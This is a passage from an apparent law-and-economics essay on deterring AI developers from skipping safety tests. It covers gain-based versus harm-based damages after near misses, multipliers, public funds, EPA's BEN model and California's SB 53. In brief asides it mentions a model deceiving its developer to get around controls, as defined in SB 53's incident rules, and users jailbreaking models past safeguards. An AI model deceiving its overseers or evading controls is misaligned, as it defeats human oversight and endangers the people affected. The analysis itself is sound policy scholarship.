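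Twenty-five years before Cooter and Porat's article appeared, Levmore and Stuntz had already considered multiplying the gain to make disgorgement work. They object that the right multiplier differs between industries and even between individual injurers. It is 1.33 in their main example, but 2 if an injurer's negligence has a 50% chance of causing harm of 110 and otherwise causes none. They consider the need to calculate these multipliers a good reason to prefer ordinary damages, and they say that no legal system relies on disgorgement to control careless injury.

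The same difficulty would arise with AI developers. Two companies might each gain $50 million by skipping the same test. One sells its system to hospitals, where people notice accidents and keep records, and has a 20% probability of liability. The other sells a system that works unattended inside other companies' software, where accidents are hard to trace, and has a 2% probability. The scaled gain award is $250 million for the first company and $2.5 billion for the second. If a legislature fixed a single multiplier of ten, the second company would skip the test because it would expect to pay $10 million, less than its $50 million gain.

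The multiplier can also change the probability of liability on which it is based. Hylton and Miceli point out that if only one victim in ten sues, a court might multiply damages by ten. The larger award might then persuade every victim to sue, and the injurer would pay ten times the harm. In the running example, suppose that the prospect of sharing $500 million raised the probability of liability from 10% to 20%. The developer's expected payment would be $100 million, although an award of $250 million would have been enough. To set the right award, the court has to use the probability that applies once victims and their lawyers know about the award.

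Harm-based awards for near misses face the same difficulties. Levmore and Stuntz were comparing disgorgement with ordinary compensation, which needs no multiplier in their example because the injurer pays for whatever harm it actually does. But compensation after a near miss leaves out the catastrophe that could have happened. A court that wants the developer to bear the $2 billion risk has to divide by the same 10% as a court that starts from the $50 million gain, so it faces the same differences between developers and the same response from potential plaintiffs.

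### Making it profitable to be a victim

The other objection is that victims may receive more than they lost. Levmore and Stuntz describe an injurer that again saves 50, with a 50% chance of causing harm of 80, a 25% chance of causing harm of 60 and a 25% chance of causing none. Multiplying the saving by 1.33 gives an award of about 66.67. When the harm is 60, this leaves the victims better off than if they had not been injured. People then have less reason to avoid accidents, and some may even seek them out. Levmore and Stuntz also worry that if the first victim to sue could collect a large sum, an employee might agree with an outsider to behave carelessly so that the outsider could claim it.

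The multiplier in their example makes injury only slightly profitable, but in the running example the punitive damages are $490 million, or 49 times the $10 million the victims lost. A user who could provoke an AI system into a small, harmful failure might be tempted to do so, and an employee of the developer would be well placed to help. A harm-based award has the same problem on a larger scale. In Weil's clinical trial, each participant would receive punitive damages of 200 times their loss.

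One possible reply is to pay most of the punitive damages into a public fund. Deterrence depends mainly on what the developer pays, so Craswell treats fines paid to the state and damages paid to victims as interchangeable for most of his analysis. Levmore and Stuntz suggest that the excess could compensate people whom the same defendant injures later, or plaintiffs whose losses exceed what their own defendants gained. They count the cost of running such a system against it. They also think the first plaintiff to identify the wrongdoer might need an extra reward, because a victim who receives only compensation may not bother to look for evidence of a skipped safety test.

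Several American states already do something similar. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko list statutes in Alaska and Missouri that send half of punitive damages to the state, and statutes in Georgia and Indiana that send three-quarters. A main purpose of these laws was to prevent windfalls to plaintiffs, and they say that states stopped adopting them after the Supreme Court limited the size of punitive awards. At a rate of 75%, the state would receive $367.5 million of the $490 million. The victims would still get $122.5 million on top of their compensation, more than 12 times what they lost. The state's share would have to be much higher to remove most of the profit from being injured.

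A higher public share would give the two sides more reason to settle without the state. At a 75% share, victims who were certain to win would together receive $132.5 million after a trial, while the developer would pay $500 million. Both would prefer to settle for $300 million if the state had no claim on a settlement. A developer that anticipated this settlement would face an expected cost of $30 million, less than the $50 million it gains by skipping the test. A statute that created a public fund would therefore have to give the state its share of settlements too, or require a court to approve them.

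## The case for combining gain and harm

A scaled gain award leaves no room for error, and a harm-based award requires a jury to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that never happened. Courts could try to reduce these problems by adding a margin to the gain, using gain in some cases and harm in others, or calculating both amounts and awarding the larger.

### Adding a margin to the gain

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, mainly defend harm-based damages, because if damages are based on gain, even a small underestimate can make a very harmful act profitable. In their closing remarks, however, they suggest that in negligence cases a court could award the gain plus an extra amount, large enough that the award will probably deter even if the court has underestimated the gain.

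Proponents of combining gain and harm argue that it can reduce litigation costs. They cite research on American lawsuits other than car accident cases, which found that the parties spent nearly a dollar on legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability. If larger awards cost more to impose, a smaller award that still deters is better. A developer that runs the test usually has nothing to litigate, so the smaller award saves money only in lawsuits that happen anyway, for example because a developer misjudged its chances.

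In the running example, adding half to the scaled gain award raises it from $500 million to $750 million. The developer then expects to pay $75 million for skipping the test and gains only $50 million, so it runs the test. If the court underestimated the gain by a third, at about $33 million, adding half would still bring the award to $500 million. The same is true if the court got the gain right but put the probability of liability at 15% instead of 10%.

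Smaller errors can add up. If the court put the gain at $40 million and the probability at 12.5%, the award would be $480 million even with the margin. The developer would expect to pay $48 million and would skip the test.

The margin also has to cover the developer's own mistakes about its probability of liability. An award of $750 million deters a developer that thinks this probability is at least 6.7%. A developer that thinks the probability is 5% would expect to pay only $37.5 million, so the court would have to award more than $1 billion to deter it.

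Polinsky and Shavell do not say how large the margin should be. In the running example this hardly matters, because the court could award ten times the scaled gain, or $5 billion, and the award would still be only about a quarter of the harm-based one. But if skipping the test gained the developer $1.8 billion, the scaled gain award would be $18 billion, and a 50% margin would raise it to $27 billion, more than the harm-based award of $20.01 billion. The argument from cost would then favour the harm-based award.

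The case for a margin also depends on courts judging negligence correctly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that under strict liability a gain-based award deters people whose gain far exceeds the harm they cause, and a margin would make this worse. Under negligence those people are not liable, so the size of the award does not affect them unless a court wrongly finds them negligent.

### Using each measure some of the time

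Huang's *The Equipoise Effect* argues that if courts ordered disgorgement in some cases and harm-based damages in the rest, companies would behave as if courts always awarded harm-based damages. A company that has to give up exactly its net gain breaks even, so the prospect of disgorgement gives it no reason to act or to hold back. Only the prospect of harm-based damages affects its choice.

Let g be the company's gain, r the other remedy, and p the chance that the court uses it. With probability p the company ends up with g − r, and otherwise it ends up with nothing. Acting is worthwhile if

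p(g − r) > 0

Dividing by p leaves g > r, which is also the condition if the court always uses the other remedy. The size of the chance p does not matter as long as it is greater than zero.

Huang's main example is a chemical company that knows one of its train cars will leak on the next trip. The spill would do $90,000 of damage, and the company is strictly liable. The court has a two-thirds chance of awarding compensation and a one-third chance of ordering the company to give up what it saved by not replacing the car. If a replacement costs $30,000, the company expects to pay $70,000 for the spill ($60,000 in compensation and $10,000 in disgorgement), so it replaces the car. If a replacement costs $150,000, it expects to pay $110,000 for the spill, so it lets the car leak. It would make the same choices if it always had to pay $90,000 in compensation.

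Huang's basic analysis assumes that the act is certain to cause harm and that liability always follows. He notes that where either is uncertain, the court needs a multiplier like Cooter and Porat's. In the running example, the court would therefore mix the scaled gain award of $500 million with the harm-based award of $20.01 billion. If each applies to half of near misses, the developer's expected payment is about $1.03 billion, twenty times its gain, so it runs the test.

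The following table shows that the proportions matter little. The last column is for a strictly liable developer that would gain $3 billion by skipping the test, which is more than the expected harm of $2.001 billion. Its scaled gain award would be $30 billion, and the table assumes the developer could pay it.

| Share of near misses that bring the harm-based award | Expected payment if the gain is $50 million | Expected payment if the gain is $3 billion |
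|---|---|---|
| All | $2.001 billion | $2.001 billion |
| Half | $1.03 billion | $2.50 billion |
| One in a hundred | $70 million | $2.99 billion |
| None | $50 million | $3 billion |

In the first three rows, the developer with the smaller gain runs the test and the one with the larger gain skips it, as optimal deterrence requires. In the last row, both developers are indifferent between running the test and skipping it.

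### What the mix requires

The court needs less information than if it had to compare the two measures in every case. It has to know the gain when it takes away the gain, and the harm when it charges for the harm. In a near-miss case it also has to know the probability of liability, whichever measure it uses. The developer doesn't need to know how often courts use each measure.

But the developer must believe there is some chance of a harm-based award. If it knows that the court in its own case will order disgorgement, what other courts do makes no difference to it.

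The harm-based awards also have to be representative. Huang warns that if courts award compensation after a chemical company's large spills and order disgorgement after its small ones, the company faces damages based on more than the average harm. With AI, damages could easily be based on less than the average harm, because a jury may find a modest risk easier to estimate than an enormous one.

Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the expected harm from a catastrophe is $20 million or $3.98 billion, an average of roughly $2 billion. Juries can estimate only the smaller risk, for which the harm-based award is $210 million including compensation. For the larger risk, they use the scaled gain award of $500 million instead. The developer's expected payment is 10% of the average of these two awards, or $35.5 million, so it skips the test. Courts would have done better to use the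 scaled gain award in both cases.

Disgorgement also has to remove exactly the gain. Huang describes an advertising firm that breaks a contract to work for a better-paying client. Even if the firm gives up the profit from that job, it keeps the relationship with the new client, which may be worth more. A developer that launches early may similarly win users who stay for years. If those users are worth $20 million and the court overlooks this, the true gain is $70 million. The developer still runs the test if half of near misses bring a harm-based award, but skips it if only one in a hundred does, because its expected payment is then about $69.5 million, less than its gain.

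Huang regards combining gain and harm as a partial answer to Polinsky and Shavell. Errors in measuring the gain matter less if courts sometimes base damages on the harm instead, because the company still expects to pay for some of the harm. The more often courts use the harm, the less these errors matter.

Legal costs have the opposite effect. If a company pays legal costs of x under either remedy, and p is the probability that the court awards harm-based damages, the company acts only when its gain exceeds the harm by more than x / p. If courts award harm-based damages in only one case in a hundred, $1 million in legal costs discourages useful conduct as much as an additional $100 million of harm would. Huang suggests subtracting the legal costs from the disgorgement award, which reduces the distortion to the $1 million that would exist under harm-based damages alone.

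### When no court can measure the harm

Huang designed the mix for harm that courts can measure in some cases but not in others. American courts often award little or nothing when they consider a loss too speculative. In one case he cites, a publisher broke its promise to publish an author's book, and the author recovered only nominal damages because New York's highest court thought his lost royalties too uncertain. Courts would avoid both guesswork and awards of nothing if they took away the defendant's gain when the loss is too uncertain to measure and awarded ordinary damages when it is clear.

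One of Huang's examples is a near miss in which an oil company skips customary safety checks and causes a spill, but unusual seismic conditions seal the well and very little oil escapes. Huang suggests that a regulator could take away what the company saved by skipping the checks and rely on penalties for spills with more typical damage to deter the industry.

This doesn't carry over to uninsurable catastrophes. The cases with typical damage would be the catastrophes themselves, after which nobody can collect anything, so the harm-based awards also have to come from near misses. If no jury can ever estimate the catastrophic risk, every near miss will lead to the scaled gain award, and the developer will be indifferent again.

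Compensation for the near miss also cannot replace the harm-based award. Huang imagines that investigators trace only one in three outbreaks of food poisoning to the company that sold the food. If a regulator added a penalty of twice the company's gain to the compensation, the company would make the same choices as if it paid compensation after every outbreak. In the running example, where the developer pays one time in ten, the equivalent is $10 million in compensation plus nine times the gain, or $460 million. The developer's expected payment is then $46 million, which is less than the $50 million it gains by skipping the test, so it skips the test. It would make the same choice if it always paid the $10 million, because that compensation does not include the catastrophe.

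Still, a jury does not need to estimate the catastrophe precisely. Suppose that in half of near-miss cases, the evidence supports only a cautious estimate that is a tenth of the true expected harm of $2 billion, so the jury awards $2 billion instead of $20 billion. In the other half, the jury has no evidence for an estimate and awards $500 million. The developer's expected payment is about $125 million, so it runs the test. Huang's method could therefore help with AI if experts can sometimes establish a rough minimum for the risk, perhaps because they have examined the system closely. The method needs much better estimates when the developer's gain is close to the expected harm.

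### Awarding whichever is larger

Some areas of law let the plaintiff claim either their own loss or the defendant's gain. Huang describes a packing company that used a neighbour's egg-washing machine for three years without permission. The neighbour had no plans to use, rent out or sell the machine, so he had lost nothing, but the Washington Supreme Court allowed him to claim what the company had gained.

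A plaintiff who can choose between recovering the harm and the wrongdoer's gain will usually take the larger amount. The wrongdoer then loses money if the harm exceeds its gain and breaks even otherwise. Huang points out that this produces complete deterrence as long as the wrongdoer sees some chance that the harm will be larger. A company that knows its gain is larger will only break even.

American judges use a similar rule for companies convicted of federal crimes. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 8*, the seriousness of the offence generally depends on the greatest of the company's gain, the loss it caused and an amount from a table. According to the Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, using the gain when it is greatest deters companies from seeking profit through crime, and using the loss when it is greatest gives them a reason to stop their employees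 from causing losses intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

In the running example, the rule gives the same result as a harm-based award if the jury estimates the risk correctly, because the harm-based figure of $20.01 billion is far more than the $500 million gain. The gain matters when the jury's estimate is much too low. If the jury accepted the developer's figure of 0.002% for the chance of catastrophe, the harm-based award would be only $210 million, and the rule would raise it to $500 million. But a jury that applied the Hand formula with such a low estimate would not find the developer negligent, so this protection is useful mainly where liability does not depend on the jury's view of the risk, such as where a regulation required the test.

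Choosing the larger amount also makes awards too high on average when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the correct harm-based award is $600 million, but half of juries would award $300 million and half $900 million. If the scaled gain award is $500 million, the rule raises the low awards to that amount and leaves the high ones unchanged, so the average becomes $700 million. Developers that took proper care but were wrongly found liable would pay part of the excess.

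### Treating the gain as a minimum

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases civil penalties on both gain and harm. According to EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005), a penalty should at least recover what the violator gained by breaking the rules. The agency then adds an amount for the gravity of the violation, based partly on the harm. Recovering the gain is partly a matter of fairness, since it puts the violator back where it would have been if it had complied.

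In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit* (2005), a panel of outside experts, mostly economists, criticised this approach for not putting a monetary value on the harm and for ignoring the chance that a violator would escape punishment. The panel wrote that if a company fails to install a $100 safety valve and spills 10,000 gallons of crude oil on a sensitive coast, $100 is not a sensible starting point for the penalty.

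In the running example, ignoring the chance of escape would leave a large gap for the gravity component to fill. A gain-only award plus compensation comes to $60 million, so the gravity component would have to be $440 million, almost nine times the gain, just to make the developer indifferent to running the test. If the court first scaled up the gain to account for the chance of escape, any additional amount would tip the developer against running the test.

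For accidents, the panel recommended using the expected harm instead of the actual harm, because the damage depends on conditions that neither the company nor the regulator can know in advance. A gravity component based on expected harm would work like Polinsky and Shavell's margin, except that it would grow with the danger. Suppose a court added a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm, divided by the probability of liability, to the scaled gain award. In the running example, this would add $2 billion, enough to deter the developer even if the court estimated its gain at zero. If the expected catastrophic harm were only $60 million, it would add $60 million, and the award would fail to deter the developer if the court understated the $50 million gain by more than $6 million.

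## Does a gain-based award avoid estimating the chance of catastrophe?

A court can calculate a gain-based award without estimating the chance of catastrophe, but it usually still needs some idea of that chance to decide whether the developer was at fault. In the running example, the court divides the $50 million gain by the 10% probability of liability to get $500 million, without using the $1 trillion harm or the 0.2% chance. But the developer owes this award only if it should have run the test, and under the Hand formula the main reason to run it is the risk of catastrophe.

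Levmore and Stuntz make the same point about disgorgement in general. Before a court can take away a gain, it has to find that the gain was unjust, so it must decide which precautions the injurer should have taken, as in an ordinary negligence case. Cooter and Porat say that their remedy generally requires different information than compensation does. They accept that some gaps in a court's information distort incentives only under compensation, and others only under their remedy.

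| What the court has to estimate | Harm-based award | Scaled gain award |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the catastrophe | A figure, to set the amount | A rough minimum, to find fault |
| Chance of the catastrophe | A figure, to set the amount | A rough minimum, to find fault |
| Probability of liability | A figure, to set the amount | A figure, to set the amount |
| Developer's gain | A rough maximum, if liability depends on fault | A figure, to set the amount |
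| Standard of care | Only if liability depends on fault | Always |

### The 0.005% threshold

To find fault under the Hand formula, the court has to decide whether the expected harm exceeded the cost of the precaution, but it doesn't need an exact figure for the harm. The test would have cost the developer $50 million, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Ignoring the small compensable harm, skipping the test was negligent if the chance of catastrophe was above one in 20,000 ($50 million divided by $1 trillion).

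The jury therefore doesn't have to choose between an expert who puts the chance at 0.01% and one who puts it at 1%. The developer was negligent and the scaled gain award is $500 million under either estimate. A harm-based award would require that choice, because the punitive damages would be $1 billion under the lower estimate and $100 billion under the higher one.

The threshold depends on the other figures. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, the chance of it happening would have to exceed 0.5%. If the test would have removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance would have to exceed 0.05%. If skipping the test had gained the developer $1.8 billion, the threshold would be 0.18%. The true chance of 0.2% is so close to that threshold that the jury would need an estimate about as precise as a harm-based award requires.

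A chance just above the threshold may also be too small for punitive damages. Recklessness involves a substantial risk, and a court might not consider one in 20,000 substantial, even when the possible harm is enormous.

A developer could also object that the catastrophe should not count, because the plaintiffs are suing over a near miss. The near miss accounts for only $1 million of expected harm, so on that basis it was reasonable to skip a $50 million test. *Misalignments in Tort Law* (Porat, 2011) describes an "alignment principle" in negligence law, under which courts consider the same risks when they set the standard of care and when they award damages, and identifies exceptions to it. A scaled gain award after a near miss would have to be another exception, since the court would count the catastrophe when finding fault but not when setting the amount.

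### When juries disagree about the risk

Polinsky and Shavell show that if courts make mistakes only about the harm, gain-based and harm-based damages deter the same conduct under a negligence rule. A court finds negligence only when its estimate of the harm exceeds the injurer's gain. An injurer found negligent therefore loses money if it must pay the estimated harm, and at best breaks even if it must give up its gain. In their basic model, harm and liability are certain and the injurer knows in advance what mistake the court will make.

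A developer deciding whether to run the test doesn't know which jury it will face. Suppose half of all juries would put the chance of catastrophe below 0.005% and find no negligence. The probability of liability then falls from 10% to 5%, and the scaled gain award should rise to $1 billion. If courts keep awarding $500 million, the developer expects to pay only half of what it gains by skipping the test, so it skips it. Uncertainty about the chance of catastrophe therefore changes the right gain-based award too, because it changes the probability of liability.

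Harm-based awards of about $20 billion would still deter the developer, even if only half of juries found it negligent.

### Statutes, industry standards and published frameworks

Courts do not always need the Hand formula to find fault. Under a standard account quoted in Guttel's *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (2007), a plaintiff must show that some untaken precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it. The Hand formula is one way to show reasonableness, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way. If a law, an industry standard or the developer's own rules already called for the precaution, the jury might not have to weigh the risk itself.

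American courts often treat the violation of a safety law as negligence, or at least as evidence of it. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may not make materially false statements about whether they followed the framework. New York will impose a similar duty to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

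Suppose the developer's framework promises that it will not release any system before completing the test. The jury then only has to decide whether the developer kept its promise, and nobody has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the near miss.

It is less clear that breaking the promise would count as negligence towards the victims. Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law preserves victims' rights under other laws, but it doesn't specify whether they can use a developer's violation of its framework to prove negligence.

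Real frameworks are also rarely so specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. If a broken promise could lead to a $500 million award, developers would have even more reason to be vague. A court could respond by treating the framework as a minimum and asking whether a reasonable developer would have promised more, but it would then have to consider the risk again.

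In both California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that they expect developers to take "due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. An earlier version of the New York law prohibited releasing a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. To apply either standard, a court would need some idea of how large the risk was.

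According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). California's law uses a threshold ten times higher. A court can use such thresholds to identify which developers have extra duties without estimating how dangerous a particular model is, but it cannot use them to decide whether a particular test was worth a six-week delay.

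An industry standard can help show what a reasonable developer would have done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that standards are emerging for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), risk analysis and outside audits. But a developer can follow common practice and still be negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not. The court compared the cost of the receiver with the value of the lost cargo. If no AI developer ran a certain test, a court could still find all of them negligent, but it would again have to compare the cost of the test with the harm the test would prevent.

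The jury may find the missing estimate in the developer's own documents. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in product liability cases can use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to show what it knew or could have foreseen. If the developer's engineers estimated the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, four times the threshold, the jury could rely on that figure instead of producing its own.

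In these cases, someone else has usually judged the risk before the court does, which was also Weil's point about regulators. A court that relies on that judgment doesn't have to estimate the risk again, but if the resulting rule was too strict or too lenient, the court repeats the mistake.

### Why strict liability does not solve the problem

Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which would remove the question of fault. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also supports strict liability, though with limits and only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. With harm-based awards, strict liability works in principle because a developer that expects to pay for the harm will itself weigh that harm against the cost of each precaution.

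Gain-based awards under strict liability discourage useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. The developer in the earlier table that would gain $3 billion by skipping the test ought to skip it, but a scaled gain award would take its entire gain. Any margin on top of that would make it run the test, at a net loss to society of about $1 billion.

The problem is worse if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the court treats its whole profit as the gain. Suppose a carefully tested system would earn $2 billion but still carries $100 million of expected harm. With a 10% probability of liability, the scaled award would be $20 billion, so the developer's expected payment would equal its whole profit. It would have no reason to release the system, even though the profit is twenty times the expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that this effect may explain why courts do not seem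 to use gain-based damages under strict liability.

A court could still combine the two by holding the developer strictly liable for the $10 million of compensation and adding a gain-based punitive award only if it finds fault. Victims could then recover their losses without proving negligence, but they would have to prove it to obtain the $490 million in punitive damages that deter the developer.

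### Estimating the probability of liability

Both awards require the court to divide by the probability of liability. That probability should be easier to estimate than the chance of catastrophe, because near misses can recur and leave records. But there may have been too few near misses so far for a reliable estimate.

Suppose investigators find 20 past releases in which developers skipped a similar test, and two of them led to successful lawsuits. The best estimate of the probability of a successful lawsuit is then 10%. But with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the scaled gain award could be anywhere from about $160 million to $4 billion.

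Missing cases can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose that 100 releases without the test lead to 20 near misses. People trace 12 of these to the developers, who pay in ten cases, eight of them through confidential settlements. The correct probability of paying is 10%, because developers pay for ten of the 100 releases.

- If the court knows only about the 12 traced accidents and the ten payments, it may put the probability at 83% and award $60 million. The developer would expect to pay $6 million and would skip the test.
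- If the court knows about all 100 releases but only the two public verdicts, it will put the probability at 2% and award $2.5 billion, five times too much.

The 83% mistake would matter less under a harm-based award. The court would award about $2.4 billion, and the developer would expect to pay about $240 million, still much more than its $50 million gain.

New reporting rules will provide only some of the missing information. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but most of the definition covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An accident that costs customers $10 million without injuring or deceiving anyone would not normally qualify.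 The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Even a complete count of accidents would not be enough, because a court also needs to know how many developers skipped the test without causing an accident.

A court might also be able to use the developer's own records, such as logs from a monitoring tool, to find out how often a system misbehaved without anyone outside the company noticing. It would then have to estimate how many of those failures would have harmed someone and how many victims would have sued successfully.

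The probability also depends on unsettled legal questions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that a developer might argue that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. The paper would limit this defence to sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers who built weak safeguards could not use it. If courts allowed the defence more widely, developers would pay for fewer accidents, and the awards in the remaining cases would have to be larger.

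### Inferring damages from accepted precautions

Another way to avoid pricing a catastrophe is to look at what people already spend to prevent one. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, develops the method behind his earlier example of a child's death, in which a $100 precaution that cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 implied damages of $1 million. He rearranges the Hand formula to find the damages L:

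L = B / p

B is the cost of a precaution that most people consider reasonable, and p is how much the precaution reduces the chance of the harm.

The court has to know how much a safety test reduces the chance of catastrophe. For everyday dangers such as car accidents, it can often use statistics, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. If experts disagree about whether the test reduces the chance by 0.2 or 0.002 percentage points, spending $50 million on it implies that avoiding a catastrophe is worth either $25 billion or $2.5 trillion. The lower the estimate, the larger the implied damages, so a developer that played down the risk would be arguing for a higher figure.

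The estimate also depends on which precaution the court considers. Cooter's formula applies where a little more care is barely worth its cost, but the safety test would be worth running even if it cost $2 billion. The $25 billion figure is therefore only a minimum, well below the $1 trillion in the example. A court could look among existing safety rules for a precaution that is barely worth its cost, but the costs of those rules vary enormously. Cooter cites research by Kip Viscusi, who found that federal safety rules cost from $100,000 per life saved, for a rule on space heaters, to $72 billion, for a 1987 standard on formaldehyde.

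Cooter also writes that the risk of a war destroying humanity may not be worth taking for any amount of money, but he sets this case aside because nobody brings tort suits over it. A suit over an AI near miss could raise the same problem.

Suppose a court used his method anyway, with the skipped test as the accepted precaution. Nobody could collect $25 billion after the catastrophe, so the court would have to charge for the risk after a near miss. Multiplying $25 billion by the same 0.2% chance gives $50 million, and dividing that by the 10% probability of liability gives $500 million, the same as the scaled gain award. The chance of catastrophe cancels out, but only because the court assumed at the start that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

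## How to measure what a developer gained by skipping a safety measure

A scaled gain award is calculated from the gain, so any error in measuring the gain carries over into the award. In the running example, the easiest part of the $50 million gain to prove is the $10 million testing cost, which a court could find in a budget or a quote from a testing firm. If the court left out the profit from launching earlier, it would divide $10 million by the 10% probability of liability and set a total award of $100 million. The developer's expected payment would be $10 million, so skipping the test would still leave it $40 million better off on average.

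### The best lawful alternative

The gain is what the developer earned by skipping the test minus what it would have earned from the most profitable lawful alternative. The EPA Science Advisory Board similarly asked how much a polluter's profits rose, or its losses fell, because it broke the rules.

In the running example, the lawful alternative is to run the test and launch six weeks later. Suppose the developer could also have launched on time with the riskiest features switched off. That launch would have been safe without the test and earned the developer $20 million less than the full launch. Its gain from skipping the test is then only $20 million, and an award of $200 million is enough to remove it. The plaintiffs might argue that the developer would never have released the system lawfully, and so claim the system's whole lifetime profit of $2 billion.

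Similar disputes arise over privacy. Chao (2021), in *Privacy Losses as Wrongful Gains*, describes a company that breaks its own privacy policy by selling customers' location data. If it would otherwise have sold no data, its profit from the sale is a wrongful gain. But the company may argue that it would have made the same money lawfully, by first changing its policy in a way customers would have accepted. Chao thinks courts should reject this argument even when the evidence supports it, because awarding nothing would not deter companies from breaking their policies.

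A developer could try the same argument if its duty to run the test came only from its published safety framework, which it could have amended. The argument fails if ordinary negligence law also required the test, because amending the framework would not have made the system safer. Switching off the risky features would have removed the danger, so a court that wants to deter without over-punishing should accept that alternative. It could still require the developer to prove that the alternative was available at the time.

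### What to count and how to prove it

The gain can have several parts, and each calls for different evidence.

| Part of the gain | Records that could prove it | What the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided | Budgets, quotes from outside testers, invoices for similar tests | It would have paid the same staff anyway |
| Cost delayed | Planned and actual test dates, the company's usual return on investment | It ran the test in the end and earned little on the money meanwhile |
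| Profit from launching earlier | Launch forecasts, weekly sales, the cost of serving users | Customers would have bought the system six weeks later |
| Lasting market share | Sign-up dates, cancellation rates, surveys of customers who switched | These customers would have come anyway, or will soon leave |
| Added company value | Presentations to investors, prices of share sales | Investors were paying for something else |

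A company that never runs the test saves its whole cost. A company that runs it late saves only what it could earn on the money in the meantime. If the test costs C, the annual return is r and the delay is t years, the saving at the date when the test was due is

C − C / (1 + r)^t

For a $10 million test, a return of 10% and a delay of half a year, this is about $465,000.

The developer will want the court to treat the cost as delayed rather than avoided. If it never intended to run the test, but ran it six months after launch because the near miss had alarmed its customers, it would say that it saved $465,000 instead of $10 million. To deter developers from skipping tests, the court should measure the saving by what the developer planned when it skipped the test, because without the near miss it would have kept the whole $10 million. Running the test late also doesn't cancel the profit from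 launching early.

### EPA's BEN model

The most developed procedure for measuring such savings is BEN, a computer model that EPA introduced in 1984 to calculate what polluters gain by complying late or not at all. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* describes annual updates to BEN's tax, inflation and interest rates.

A BEN user enters the cost of complying and the dates when the company should have complied, did comply, and will pay the penalty. BEN compares two series of payments, one for complying on time and one for what the company actually did. It adjusts both for inflation and tax and converts them to their value on the date the violation began. The difference is the company's gain as of that date. BEN then adds the return the company could have earned on this amount before paying the penalty.

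This last step would matter in a lawsuit over a near miss. Suppose the developer pays three years after skipping the test and can earn 10% a year. By then its $50 million gain has grown to about $67 million, so the total award should be about $666 million. If the court awards $500 million, the developer's expected payment is worth only about $38 million at the time of its decision, so it skips the test.

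Tax can also change the result. Companies can usually deduct the cost of complying, so at a 25% tax rate a $10 million saving leaves them $7.5 million better off. BEN uses the after-tax amount, which makes sense because violators can almost never deduct civil penalties. If a developer could deduct punitive damages, a court would have to use the pre-tax gain.

EPA designed its BEN computer model mainly for negotiating settlements. At trial, the agency relies on an expert witness instead, because nobody can cross-examine a model. The expert can use BEN, a spreadsheet or a calculator, but has to defend the result.

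A more serious limitation for AI cases is that BEN assumes the company would have had the same revenue if it had complied. It would therefore count the $10 million testing cost but miss the $40 million from launching earlier. EPA calls this extra profit an "illegal competitive advantage". A training sheet for regulators from NEWMOA (2022), an association of environmental officials in the north-eastern United States, calls it "wrongful profits" and notes that BEN does not calculate it. When EPA asked for public comments, most people who addressed the question thought no standard model could calculate it. EPA agreed and handles these gains case by case. The Science Advisory Board thought a modified version of BEN could do the arithmetic, but someone would first have to estimate the extra revenue.

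Counting only the costs avoided can also overstate the gain. Suppose a developer omits a monitoring tool that would cost one cent per query, and its system answers a billion queries. The apparent saving is $10 million. But suppose the developer would have answered only 800 million queries with the tool. The other 200 million must have brought in less than a cent of profit each, or it would have answered them even with the tool. The true gain is therefore between $8 million and $10 million.

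The Science Advisory Board found that avoided costs overstate the gain in this way both in competitive markets and under monopoly. In markets with a few large companies, the result depends on how they compete, and in one widely used model avoided costs understate the gain. The problem does not arise for a one-off test before release, because the test's cost doesn't depend on how many people use the system.

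### Skimped spending on data security

Legal scholars have proposed treating money saved on data security as a wrongful gain. Chao compares companies that are careless with data to contractors that skimp on their work. In an 1891 case, a company had contracted with New Orleans to keep 124 firefighters ready but kept no more than 70. The smaller crew coped with the fires, and the court awarded the city nothing because it had suffered no loss. Under Chao's approach, the company would have given up the wages it saved. After a data breach, a company would likewise pay the difference between what it spent on security and what it should have spent.

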